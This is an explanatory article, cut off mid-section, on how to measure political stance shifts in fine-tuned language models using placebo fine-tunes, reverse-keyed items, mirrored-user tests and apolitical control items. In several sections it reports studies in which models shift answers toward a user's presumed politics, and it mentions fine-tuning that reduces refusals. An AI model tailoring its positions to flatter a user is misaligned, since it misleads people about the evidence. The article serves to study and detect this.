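# Control items and placebo fine-tunes in political stance evaluations of language models

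## What a stance shift is and what can imitate it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people now ask these models political questions, and researchers measure the positions in the answers with questionnaires, many of them borrowed from surveys of human voters. A model's stance is the position its answers express on a political question, scored on a stated scale. A stance shift is the difference between a model's stance before and after further training. Researchers measure it by asking the same questions both times and subtracting the scores. Interpreting the difference is harder, because further training changes many things about how a model answers, and some of those changes affect the political score without changing the position.

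### Fine-tuning, test batteries and the subtraction

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains that developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word fragment in large text collections. Instruction tuning then shows it prompts paired with good answers, so that it answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" instead of another question about capitals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank rival answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Each stage changes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model.

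Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new, usually small set of examples. It adjusts the weights until the model's output resembles the examples. Because the model uses the same weights for every subject, its answers on other subjects can change too. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if it is already a finished chat product. The treated model is the model after fine-tuning on the data whose political effect the researcher wants to measure.

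A political test battery is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The best-known is the Political Compass Test. According to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), it has 62 statements, each answered on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and its website uses an unpublished formula to convert the answers into a social and an economic score between −10 and +10. Agreement is left-wing on some statements and right-wing on others, so researchers who do their own scoring first reverse the scores on some items. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), for instance, uses a five-point scale re-coded to a single political direction.

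Other batteries make the model pick from labelled options. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and had them choose support, oppose, neutral or not sure. The models also wrote free replies, which an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's written answers) sorted into the same categories. Human annotators checked 35 cases and found the judge right on 31 of the direct replies and 28 of the quote comments.

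Open questions are closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice questions, but a judge has to score every answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of what people do with a chatbot. Its evaluation uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and a grader model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five forms of bias, including voicing personal political opinions and refusing political questions without good reason.

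Whatever the format, the stance shift on a question p is

Δ(p) = s̄(p, treated model) − s̄(p, base model),

where s̄ is the mean score over repeated answers to the same question. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, use this form and then average over the questions in a category. If the base model averages 5.0 on a 0–9 scale and the treated model 6.2, the shift is +1.2, and whether that is a move to the left or to the right depends on the question.

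A shift in stance is also harder to judge than a stance itself. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used three judge models to score answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The judges ranked the tested models' starting positions almost identically, with pairwise correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less on the shifts after a user disclosed both an identity and an opinion, where correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.76.

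### Two sports-team models that drifted the same way

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) guessed that a model that likes teams from the coastal United States would become more liberal, and one that likes Southern teams more conservative. Terry fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, separately on 98 coastal examples and 99 Southern ones. Every example had the same question, asking for the model's favorite sports team, and an answer that gave only a team's name. Clemson's football, basketball and baseball teams counted as three examples. Training made four passes over the data, with a learning rate of 2e-4 and a LoRA adapter (a small trainable add-on to the weights) of rank 32.

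Terry preregistered a battery of nine questions, each asking for a single digit from 0 to 9. High numbers are liberal on six of them: support for gay marriage, abortion, immigration, social welfare spending and the Democratic Party, and concern about climate change. The other three are reverse-keyed, so high numbers are conservative: support for the immigration enforcement agency ICE, the Second Amendment and the Republican Party. All nine are off-topic items, which are political questions on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

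Terry used the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers. The interface exposes the five most likely next tokens with their probabilities, which Terry rescaled to sum to one. The base model put over 95% of its probability on one digit for eight of the nine questions, and over 99% for five. Both fine-tuned models spread their probability more widely. On some questions the distribution only widened around the old peak, while on others its center moved by several points. The changes had no partisan direction. Both models supported the second amendment more than the base model did, and both also supported abortion. Most importantly, the coastal and Southern models resembled each other.

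Next Terry picked out answers that looked radical compared with the base model's, such as 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, placed each in the conversation as if the model had just given it, and asked 50 times for the reason. Some replies defended the number, while others took it back ("My response should have been a 9") or contradicted it ("Marriage equality is a basic human right"). A few were nonsense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection" in a reply about abortion. The coastal model was the more incoherent of the two. A retraction alone is weak evidence, since Terry supplied the number and the model might seldom have chosen it. But the fine-tuned models had similar trouble explaining ordinary answers that matched the base model's, while the base model almost always justified its own. The radical answers are therefore poor evidence of new convictions.

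### What the opposed pair controls for

Terry had no control group in the usual sense, but the two fine-tunes partly control for each other. Each model's shift can be split into a part common to both models and a regional part. If, to use invented numbers, the coastal model moves by +1.5 on some question and the Southern model by +1.3, subtracting one from the other cancels the common part and leaves 0.2 for the contrast between the regions. The remaining 1.3 or so appears in both models, so it cannot come from that contrast. Terry's result follows this pattern, which is why it counts against the regional hypothesis even though both models changed a good deal.

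The pair doesn't show what the common part consists of, because both data sets were about sport and the United States, repeated a single question, taught blunt one-line preferences, and went through the same training. The average of the two shifts isn't a clean estimate of the common part either, because regional effects need not be equal and opposite. Political cues in prompts, for example, have unequal effects. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, told six models that the person asking was a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat, and the conservative cue moved the answers about eight times as far.

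### Terry's explanations and the missing controls

Terry's leading suggestion is that the models learned to express opinions at all. When the base model explained its scores, it tended to begin by denying that it had personal opinions, and it usually gave the Republican Party a 5. On a scale that allows no refusal, a 5 can mean a moderate view or no view. Two fine-tunes on only blunt preferences may have removed the habit of denying opinions, whatever the teams were.

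A placebo fine-tune would have tested this by training the same base model, with the same settings, on about a hundred one-line answers naming a favorite dish. If the dish model's political answers had spread and moved like those of the sports models, the teams would have been irrelevant. Apolitical control items, which are questions with no political content asked and scored like the political ones, would also have helped. Timoneda used pineapple on pizza as a topic with nothing at stake. If Terry's models had also left the middle of the scale on pineapple, the change would have been in voicing preferences generally. Terry also allows that sport itself contributed something, which a placebo of one-line sports facts with no favorites would test.

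Another possible explanation, which Terry does not discuss, lies in the training data. The data paired one question with about a hundred different answers, so fine-tuning trained the model to spread its probability over many replies. If this carried over to the digits, it alone would flatten the base model's sharp peaks. A second placebo, with a hundred different questions and one answer to each, would separate this effect from that of learning to have favorites.

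Incoherence, which Terry documents in the elaborations, can also imitate a stance shift, because answering partly at random pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. The base model's usual answer on gay marriage was 9. Suppose a fine-tuned model keeps that position but picks a digit uniformly at random 30% of the time. Its mean becomes 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 7.65, an apparent conservative shift of 1.35 points. On the Republican Party, where the usual answer was 5, the same randomness lowers the mean by only 0.15. A model that has become less coherent therefore looks more moderate, especially on topics where its usual answer was far from the middle. Factual questions with a one-digit answer, such as the number of sides of a triangle, would have exposed this, because a change in political stance would not change the answers.

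### Other effects that move a score

Agreement bias is a tendency to endorse statements regardless of their content. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a personality inventory to 56 models and found that a preference for one end of the scale, regardless of content, accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% among humans. In a battery like Terry's, a model that adds one point to every answer gains six liberal points and three conservative ones, for a net liberal shift of a third of a point per question. The reverse-keyed items reveal the bias because support rises for both liberal and conservative statements.

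Agreeing with the user is different from agreeing with the statement, because the model's answer depends on who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, the share of partisan survey questions on which a model's answers lay closer to Democrats than to Republicans fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed it by at most 5 points. A fine-tune that makes a model more or less accommodating can therefore change its score under the default prompt without changing any position it would hold regardless of who asks. Repeating the battery with different askers checks for this. Fu and colleagues also separate a user's stated opinion from the user's identity, and find that a model susceptible to one is not necessarily susceptible to the other.

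Fine-tuning often makes models refuse less, even when the data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found this with two general-purpose instruction datasets on two small models. The effect on a political score depends on how the researcher counts refusals. For example, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), a base model might score −0.5 on each of four questions and refuse another six. If refusals count as 0, the base model averages −0.2, and a treated model that answers all ten at −0.5 appears to have moved left by 0.3. If refusals are left out, the shift is zero. Timoneda measures engagement as a separate outcome and counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal.

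Answer-format drift is a change in how the model uses letters, numbers, option positions or refusals, without a change in its political stance. In the simplest case, the model stops giving usable answers. Kamal and colleagues planned 2,880 runs of the Political Compass Test but obtained 2,693, because they discarded every run in which a fine-tuned model failed to answer a question. Their scores therefore describe only the completed runs.

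A standard benchmark can miss capability loss, a decline in a model's ability to understand questions and answer them coherently. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked narrowly fine-tuned models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had a judge group the answers into incompatible positions. The fine-tunes contradicted themselves far more than ordinary chat models did, but most of them showed no drop in their scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

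The last two effects concern the training itself. Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tunes on politically neutral text moved Political Compass scores about as readily as fine-tunes on political text, so a shift from the base model does not by itself show that the content of the data caused it. Scores can also shift by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tune with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes reruns, with new seeds, of fine-tunes that had seemed to amplify a trait. The increase in sycophancy recurred in 5 of 10 reruns, and the increase in a trait labelled "lucky" recurred in none. The noise isn't always large, since Kamal and colleagues found three seeds of one fine-tune statistically indistinguishable,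 but Terry trained each model only once and so can't tell how much of a shift is due to chance.

The table pairs each effect with the control that detects it.

| Spurious effect | How it passes for a stance shift | Control that detects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement bias | The treated model endorses more of everything, and an unbalanced battery scores the surplus as political | Reverse-keyed items: endorsement rises on both sides |
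| Agreement with the user | The treated model follows the asker's presumed politics more or less closely than the base model | The same questions from askers with different stated identities: the shift depends on who asks |
| Answer-format drift | A new preference for certain digits, letters or positions changes the totals | Shuffled options, a count of unusable answers, and open questions on the same issues |
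| Fewer refusals | Leanings that the base model withheld enter the average | A separate refusal rate, and a shift recomputed on the questions both models answer |
| Capability loss | Partly random answers pull the average towards the middle of the scale | Factual questions in the same format, and repeated sampling to catch contradictions |
| Effect of any fine-tuning | Training moves the score whatever the data contain | A placebo fine-tune, whose stance the researcher subtracts from the treated model's to get the net shift |
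| Run-to-run noise | One run happens to land away from the base model | Several fine-tunes on the same data with different seeds: the shift is no larger than the spread among them |

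## Separating agreement from position with reverse-keyed items

If a fine-tuned model endorses more statements on both political sides, part of its apparent shift is agreement bias. Measuring that part requires an account of how position and bias combine in a single answer. In June 2026, Meyer and colleagues applied such an account from the psychology of human questionnaires to language models. Using it requires only the average answer to each kind of statement.

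### The response model

For one respondent and one statement,

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), and θ is the respondent's position on the same scale. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed statement, where agreement indicates a high θ, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b is positive for a respondent that leans towards agreeing whatever the statement says, and negative for one that leans towards disagreeing. The noise is specific to each item and averages out over many items.

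Suppose that agreement with the forward items is right-wing. A respondent with θ = 2.2 is then 0.8 points left of the midpoint, and without bias it averages 2.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. A bias of 0.6 raises both averages by 0.6. Using both kinds of item is enough to separate position from bias, because a change in position moves the two averages in opposite directions, while bias moves them in the same direction.

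Write F for the mean answer to the forward items and R for the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones. Setting k to +1 and then to −1 gives

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes b, and adding them removes θ. The estimates are therefore

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m.

To measure a stance shift, the researcher computes both estimates before and after fine-tuning and subtracts. The midpoint cancels, so the change in position is half the difference between the changes in F and R, and the change in bias is half their sum. Subtracting also removes constant effects of wording. If the forward statements are more extreme than the reverse-keyed ones, the imbalance is the same for both models, provided they answer the same items and neither model's answers are stuck at an end of the scale.

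### What an unbalanced battery measures

For example, fine-tuning might raise a base model's forward mean from 2.2 to 3.0 and its reverse mean from 3.8 to 4.2. Before fine-tuning, position is θ = 3 + (2.2 − 3.8)/2 = 2.2 and agreement is b = (2.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 0. Afterwards, θ = 3 + (3.0 − 4.2)/2 = 2.4 and b = (3.0 + 4.2)/2 − 3 = 0.6. A test with only forward items would show a rightward shift of 0.8, of which 0.2 comes from position and 0.6 from agreement, while a test with only reverse-keyed items would show a leftward shift of 0.4.

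Most batteries lie somewhere between these extremes. Let p be the share of reverse-keyed items. The usual scoring flips each reverse-keyed answer around the midpoint, turning R into 2m − R, and then averages over everything:

(1 − p)F + p(2m − R) = (1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b.

The score contains the position plus a fraction of the bias, and that fraction is zero only when p is one half. The same fine-tune gives very different results depending on p.

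| Share of reverse-keyed items (p) | Apparent rightward shift | Due to position | Due to agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

Törnberg and Schimmel hand-coded the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and found 36 on which agreement is right-wing, 20 on which it is left-wing and 6 without political content. On the social axis alone, the count was 25 to 10. They estimate that this imbalance pushes a mildly agreeable respondent about 0.26 points to the right on a scale from −2 to +2. A respondent who chose plain "agree", worth one point, on every statement would get this score, which is the 16 surplus right-wing statements divided by 62. The models they tested still scored well to the left, so agreement bias can't explain that result, but it could easily explain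 a small move to the right after fine-tuning.

Counting statements gives only an approximate p for this test, because the official scoring weights them unequally. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed the weights from a few hundred queries to the test's website. In the reconstruction, 18 statements affect the economic score and 43 affect the social score. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. p should therefore be the reverse-keyed statements' share of the total weight, calculated separately for each axis.

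A researcher with an unbalanced battery can still recover the position by averaging agreement with the two kinds of item separately and taking half the difference. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) did essentially this for politics in *Only a Little to the Left*. They collected 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and two international values surveys, scored a model's agreement with the left-wing and right-wing statements separately, and took half the difference as its political bias. A model that agrees equally with every statement scores zero, even if one side has more statements. The estimate is imprecise when there are only a handful of reverse-keyed items, because their average is noisy.

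### How large the bias is

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and compared the answers with those of about a million people. The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. The study's "agree bias" is the mean score on forward items minus the mean score on reverse-keyed items after flipping, which on a five-point scale is F + R − 6, or 2b. It was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4 (b = 0.3) and 1.5 for the other two models (b = 0.75). GPT-4's agree bias was higher than that of 89% of the human respondents, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

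Meyer and colleagues asked how much of the difference between models comes from this bias. They tested 46 open-weight chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary ones on 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure a single trait. Five were the scales of a 300-item personality inventory, and the other 24 measured attitudes to risk through questionnaires and choices between gambles. They presented each item in a fresh conversation, in the wording given to people, and used the model's most probable answer.

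Their main test uses the correlation between F and R across respondents. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mostly in position, because those with a high F have a low R, and positive if they differ mostly in bias, because F and R then rise and fall together. Across the five personality traits, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 models. Without the five models that gave the same number to every item, the correlations were still +0.55 to +0.74.

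When position and bias vary independently, the share of the variance that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation. This formula gives the figures of 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. The share can be high because models differ a lot in bias or because they hardly differ in position, and the models did cluster near the midpoint on the traits. The share therefore does not estimate how much of a particular fine-tune's stance shift is bias.

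Among the open-weight models, bias fell only weakly with size. Its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, significantly so on two of the five traits. Across the instruments that contain both kinds of item, their average bias was about half that of the open-weight models but still more than twice that of the average human profile.

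The bias also makes internal consistency, a common quality check, unreliable. Internal consistency is how strongly the answers to a scale's different items correlate, and Cronbach's alpha is its standard measure. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models reached alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally indicate a coherent trait. On balanced scales, consistency fell to about zero. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items (−0.41 in people). High consistency on a one-sided political battery is therefore not evidence that the battery measures a political position.

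These items are about personality and risk, not politics, and Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to other domains. The average bias was 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality scales, so its size in one domain is a poor guide to its size in another. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. A political evaluation therefore has to estimate b from its own items.

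*Framing the Narrative* includes a treatment in which ten models rated statements with opposed political premises, for example that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it contributes to growth. The scoring reversed the answers on one side and then took the difference between the sides, which yields 2b, the same quantity as the agree bias of 2023. The difference was positive for all ten models, ranging from 0.34 to 1.26 points on a five-point scale, so b would lie between 0.17 and 0.63. A bias that large could obscure a modest shift in stance. But these are upper estimates, because the statements were written independently of each other and a consistent person could accept both premises. The study treats the contrast as a difference in agreement and not purely as a change in policy stance.

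### Negation and the word "no"

The quickest way to make a reverse-keyed item is to keep the claim unchanged and ask whether the model disagrees with it. Braun (2025) tested the effect of such changes in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* by asking five models questions about legal texts in several phrasings. The neutral phrasing offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Others asked for a yes or no answer to whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, or whether the model disagrees that it is valid.

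In English, models answered "no" to a plain yes-or-no question between 31% and 203% more often than they chose the equivalent second option when the options were named. When models were asked whether they disagreed with a claim, "no" amounted to agreeing with it, but four of the five still said "no" more often than they had picked the second option in the neutral phrasing. Llama-3.3-70B was the exception. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whether it means disagreement or agreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

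Whether "no" became more common depends on the comparison. In the disagree questions, "no" endorses the claim, so the matching neutral answer is the first option, and "no" was rarer than that. Gemma chose the first option in 2,985 of 3,394 English questions but answered "no" to only 1,605 of the disagree questions. Pairing the agree and disagree versions removes the need for a neutral comparison, because a consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of each pair, or 3,394 times in all. In Braun's counts, four of the models gave between 4,076 and 4,414 yeses, and GPT-4o gave 3,335. By this measure, most of the models either lean towards "yes" or partly overlook the "dis" in "disagree". "No" did become more common in the simpler questions, but a preference for whichever option the neutral phrasing named first would also produce that rise. Either way, a model's answer to "do you disagree?" doesn't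 reliably show its view of the claim.

Negating the statement itself also causes problems. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 moral dilemmas, worded both as "they should" and as "they should not" do something. If every answer is either agree or disagree and no action counts as merely optional, a consistent model's two agreement rates sum to 1. For four small open-weight models, the sum fell short by 0.54 because they agreed with only about a quarter of the proposals in either wording. The American commercial models as a group fell short by 0.08, and the Chinese ones exceeded 1 by 0.16.

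Elkins and Chun attribute the small models' shortfall to a failure to process negation. A general tendency to disagree would produce the same total, and one of their dilemmas supports that explanation. In it, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The American models agreed in 40% of runs that he should rob it and in only 2% that he should not. A model that ignored the word "not" would have agreed equally often with both sentences.

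*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) provides the closest evidence on political stance. It used 239 policy statements from voting advice websites, for example that event organizers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. Each statement was reversed in two ways, once with "not" and once with an opposite expression, here "should be unable to". Four open-weight models rated every version 30 times on a seven-point scale. When a model took a clear side on both a statement and its reversal, it failed to switch sides in up to 27% of cases for Gemma-3-4B, the worst of the four, and 14.3% for Qwen3-14B, the best. Rewrites that kept the meaning caused fewer errors.

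Models failed more often on complicated sentences. When Huang and colleagues combined "not" with a construction of the form "What organizers should be able to request is ...", the failure rate was between 29% and 48%. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found a similar problem with general-knowledge questions, where models often repeat their original answer when the question is negated.

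A model that agrees with both a statement and its negation may have missed the "not" or may tend to agree regardless of content. Meyer and colleagues separated these explanations for personality items by repeating their analysis with only the reverse-keyed items that contain no negation. The correlations changed by at most 0.08, so agreement bias isn't just a by-product of misread negations. Nobody has published the same check for political items.

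### How to write the opposite statement

A reverse-keyed item should affirm the opposite claim. If the forward statement is "Taxes on high incomes are already high enough", the reverse-keyed item could be "Taxes on high incomes are too low". A model that agrees with every statement raises its forward and reverse-keyed averages equally, which leaves the half-difference unchanged.

Rewording the question as "Do you disagree that taxes on high incomes are already high enough?" cancels a preference for the word "yes" but not a tendency to endorse whatever claim is presented. A model that endorses every claim says "yes" when asked whether it agrees and "no" when asked whether it disagrees, exactly as a convinced opponent of higher taxes would, so the tendency still affects the estimate of the model's position. Asking whether the model agrees with the opposite claim cancels both biases.

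Reversing the answer scale, so that 1 means strong agreement instead of strong disagreement, has a similar limitation. It can expose a preference for high or low numbers, but it doesn't change the claim being rated. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale on every item made little difference to their results. They suggest reversing it on only half the items, which nobody has tested.

The same principle applies to yes-or-no questions. *Political Plasticity* (2026) uses one set of questions where "yes" is the left-wing answer, such as whether background checks for gun purchases should be stricter, and another where "yes" is the right-wing answer.

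The two statements must be opposites, and many plausible pairs are not. Asking whether a sensible person could agree with both statements, or reject both, catches most of the faulty pairs. A sensible person could agree with both immigration premises. Someone content with present taxes would reject both "Taxes should rise" and "Taxes should fall." Logicians call such statements contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. The test needs contradictories, of which exactly one is true. "Taxes are too low" and "Taxes are already high enough" come close, because someone content with present taxes can agree with the second.

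Such a gap matters even when the researcher only looks at shifts. If fine-tuning shifts a model's answers toward the status quo, the model will reject both "rise" and "fall" more strongly, both averages will drop, and the formula will show a growing tendency to disagree. "Should" and "should not" have the same defect in principle, since an action can be permissible without being required, but it may be small in practice. Elkins and Chun had two people classify 198 of the models' answers, and only one answer took that middle position.

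After the logical check, people who don't know the scoring can say which political side each statement favors. A pilot survey is an even better check. The pair works if respondents who accept one statement mostly reject the other and the average of the two answers is near the midpoint. Models can also help find faulty pairs. Elkins and Chun found a few models that were nearly consistent across all their dilemmas, including GLM-4.6 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, whose agreement rates added up to within 0.01 of 1. If models like these accept or reject both halves of a particular pair, the fault is probably in the pair rather than the models.

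The two statements in a pair should use matching vocabulary. In *Framing the Narrative*, replacing one side's term with the other's, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", moved the stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Wording each statement in its own side's favored terms makes both more attractive, which inflates b. It is also safer to keep each statement to a single claim and avoid double negatives. When Huang and colleagues put "not" in front of an opposite expression, which should restore the original meaning, the four models answered on the wrong side in 6.5% to 32.6% of cases.

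No study has directly compared affirmative opposites with negated statements in a political battery. The opposite expressions in Huang and colleagues' data, such as "unable", are still close to negations. Evaluators can find out which type works better for a particular model by using some pairs of each. If the estimated shift in position differs between the two types, the treated model probably handles negation differently from the base model. Reverse-keyed items of any type work only if the model understands them, because random answering pulls F and R towards the midpoint and shrinks the estimates of both position and bias.

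### Agreement with the user

Balanced items don't detect a model that agrees with the person asking. Add a user to the equation, with u = +1 for a right-wing user, −1 for a left-wing user and 0 for one who gives no hint, and let c be the strength with which the model follows the user:

answer = m + k(θ + cu − m) + b + noise.

Like θ, the term cu changes sign with the keying, so the half-difference cannot separate the two. A model that tailors its answers to a right-wing user agrees with right-wing statements and rejects left-wing ones, just as a model with a right-wing position would. The evaluation can detect this tailoring only by changing the user.

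The mirrored-user test does this by asking the same question once after the user has expressed a left-wing view and once after the user has expressed a right-wing view of similar length and intensity. Half the difference between the two stances estimates c. A third run with no stated view shows how far each stated view moved the model from its usual answer.

Fu and colleagues built such a test from 450 policy dilemmas. For each dilemma, they had GPT-4.1 write a short news item containing evidence for both sides and two first-person opinions that argued opposite sides using only the facts in the news item. In one example, a city raises its minimum wage, low-wage workers' hourly earnings go up by 20%, and 12% of small businesses move away. The left-wing user celebrates the higher earnings and the right-wing user deplores the departures. Neither opinion hints at the user's religion, occupation,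 age or party. Thirteen models then commented on the news items, and the judge models scored the comments on the study's scale from −10 to +10.

The gap between the answers to the right-wing and the left-wing user was 10.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 8.3 for Mistral-Small-3.2 and 1.1 for Qwen3-32B. Kimi-K2.5 had a gap of −5.2, meaning its answers moved against the user. Averaged over the models, the share of comments that left out one side's facts rose from 9% without a stated opinion to 28% with one. Part of the effect may come from models writing about whatever the user brought up, rather than from deference, because each opinion draws attention to one half of the evidence.

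Stating who the user is, without any opinion, avoids this problem but measures a different kind of susceptibility. Fu and colleagues also described the user as belonging to one of nine American political groups. Kimi-K2.5, which had resisted opinions, showed the largest gap at 15.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B's was 4.6. Across the 13 models, susceptibility to opinions and susceptibility to identities had a correlation of −0.76. When a "Committed Conservative" argued for the left-wing side, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by almost 7 points. An evaluation that mirrors only opinions or only identities can therefore miss a large change in how a model treats its users. *Framing the Narrative* found the identity effect on ordinary survey questions too. On a five-point scale, the answers given to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku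 5.5 and by 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

To apply the test to a fine-tune, the researcher runs balanced items on both the base model and the treated model. In an invented example, the base model's estimated position is 2.1 with a left-wing user and 2.3 with a right-wing user, while the treated model's estimates are 2.0 and 2.8, respectively. The average has moved right by 0.2, from 2.2 to 2.4, and c has grown from 0.1 to 0.4. Testing with only the right-wing user would have shown a shift of 0.5 to the right, and testing with only the left-wing user would have shown a shift of 0.1 to the left.

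Even when the prompt says nothing about the user, u may not be zero. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no information about the questioner, the models named the option favored by Democrats 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. If that guess influences the models' own answers, a fine-tune that only reduces sycophancy will move a model's default score to the right.

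Averaging over the two users assumes that a model moves equally far toward each, which was not the case in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. If a fine-tune taught a model to move 0.8 points toward conservative users and 0.1 toward progressive ones, the average would shift right by 0.35 even if the answers to a user of unknown politics stayed the same. Reporting the shift for each user and for the default prompt is therefore better than relying on the average alone.

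## Choosing off-topic and apolitical control items

Apolitical control items can catch several sources of false shifts at once, while reverse-keyed statements and mirrored users each catch one known source. If fine-tuning changed only a model's politics, its answers about table shapes or shelf labels should stay the same, so a change in those answers points to another cause. Epidemiologists have worked out when this kind of reasoning holds.

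### Negative control outcomes

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularized the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient or measure something the treatment can't affect. A negative control outcome is a measurement that must meet two conditions, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026). The exposure under study must not cause it, directly or indirectly, and the biases that could distort the main result must be able to distort it too.

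Political scientists call this method a placebo outcome test. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, by Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, discusses a study of whether the availability of assault weapons in neighboring US states affected gun murders in Mexico. Public order more generally might have changed at the same time, so the study also examined suicides and accidents. A general change would probably affect these too, whereas the availability of weapons should not. Eggers and colleagues add that researchers have to argue for the assumption that weapons have no effect on these outcomes, since more weapons could in principle affect suicides.

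For a fine-tuned model, the logic looks like this:

political shift = S + A + noise

control shift = S′ + A′ + noise.

S is the real change in stance, and A is the artifact, meaning everything else that systematically moves the score. S′ and A′ are the effects of the same two causes on the control item. The control item has to meet two conditions. S′ must be zero, or a real change in stance will move the control score and be mistaken for an artifact. A′ must also be nonzero whenever A is, or the political score can be wrong without any change in the control score.

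An artifact need not affect a control item as much as it affects a political item. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that a small bias on the control can accompany a large one on the main outcome. Control items are therefore better for detecting an artifact than for measuring its size.

Researchers tend to neglect the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Researchers explained why the control should share the bias of the main result in only 4.3% of these papers, and in 43.5% they didn't specify what type of bias they were looking for. Someone designing a political evaluation can avoid these omissions by writing next to each control item which artifact should affect it and why.

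### What off-topic items measure

Off-topic political items fail the first condition. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on right-wing answers about crime, and its answers about taxes also move right. Taxes don't appear in the training data, but the model may have learned a right-wing outlook that covers them too. In that case, the shift is real and not a sign that something went wrong.

Off-topic items measure how far a stance spreads, and apolitical items test whether something other than stance has changed. A researcher who uses off-topic items as negative controls will dismiss real generalization as an artifact. Without apolitical items, a researcher may mistake an artifact for generalization when answers to off-topic items change.

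In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of such spread inside the network. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that produces a number, its activation, for every word fragment the model processes. The study used four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and about 6,000 political questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. Each question had a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

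For each topic, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They ran the same text through both copies, calculated how much each neuron's activation differed between them, as a root mean square over the answer tokens, and kept the roughly 5% of neurons with the largest differences. About 4.35% of all neurons passed this threshold for all six topics, and Zhang and colleagues call them general political neurons. Another 0.65% were topic-specific. The 5% total reflects the threshold, so the interesting result is that roughly 87% of the neurons that stood out for one topic stood out for all six.

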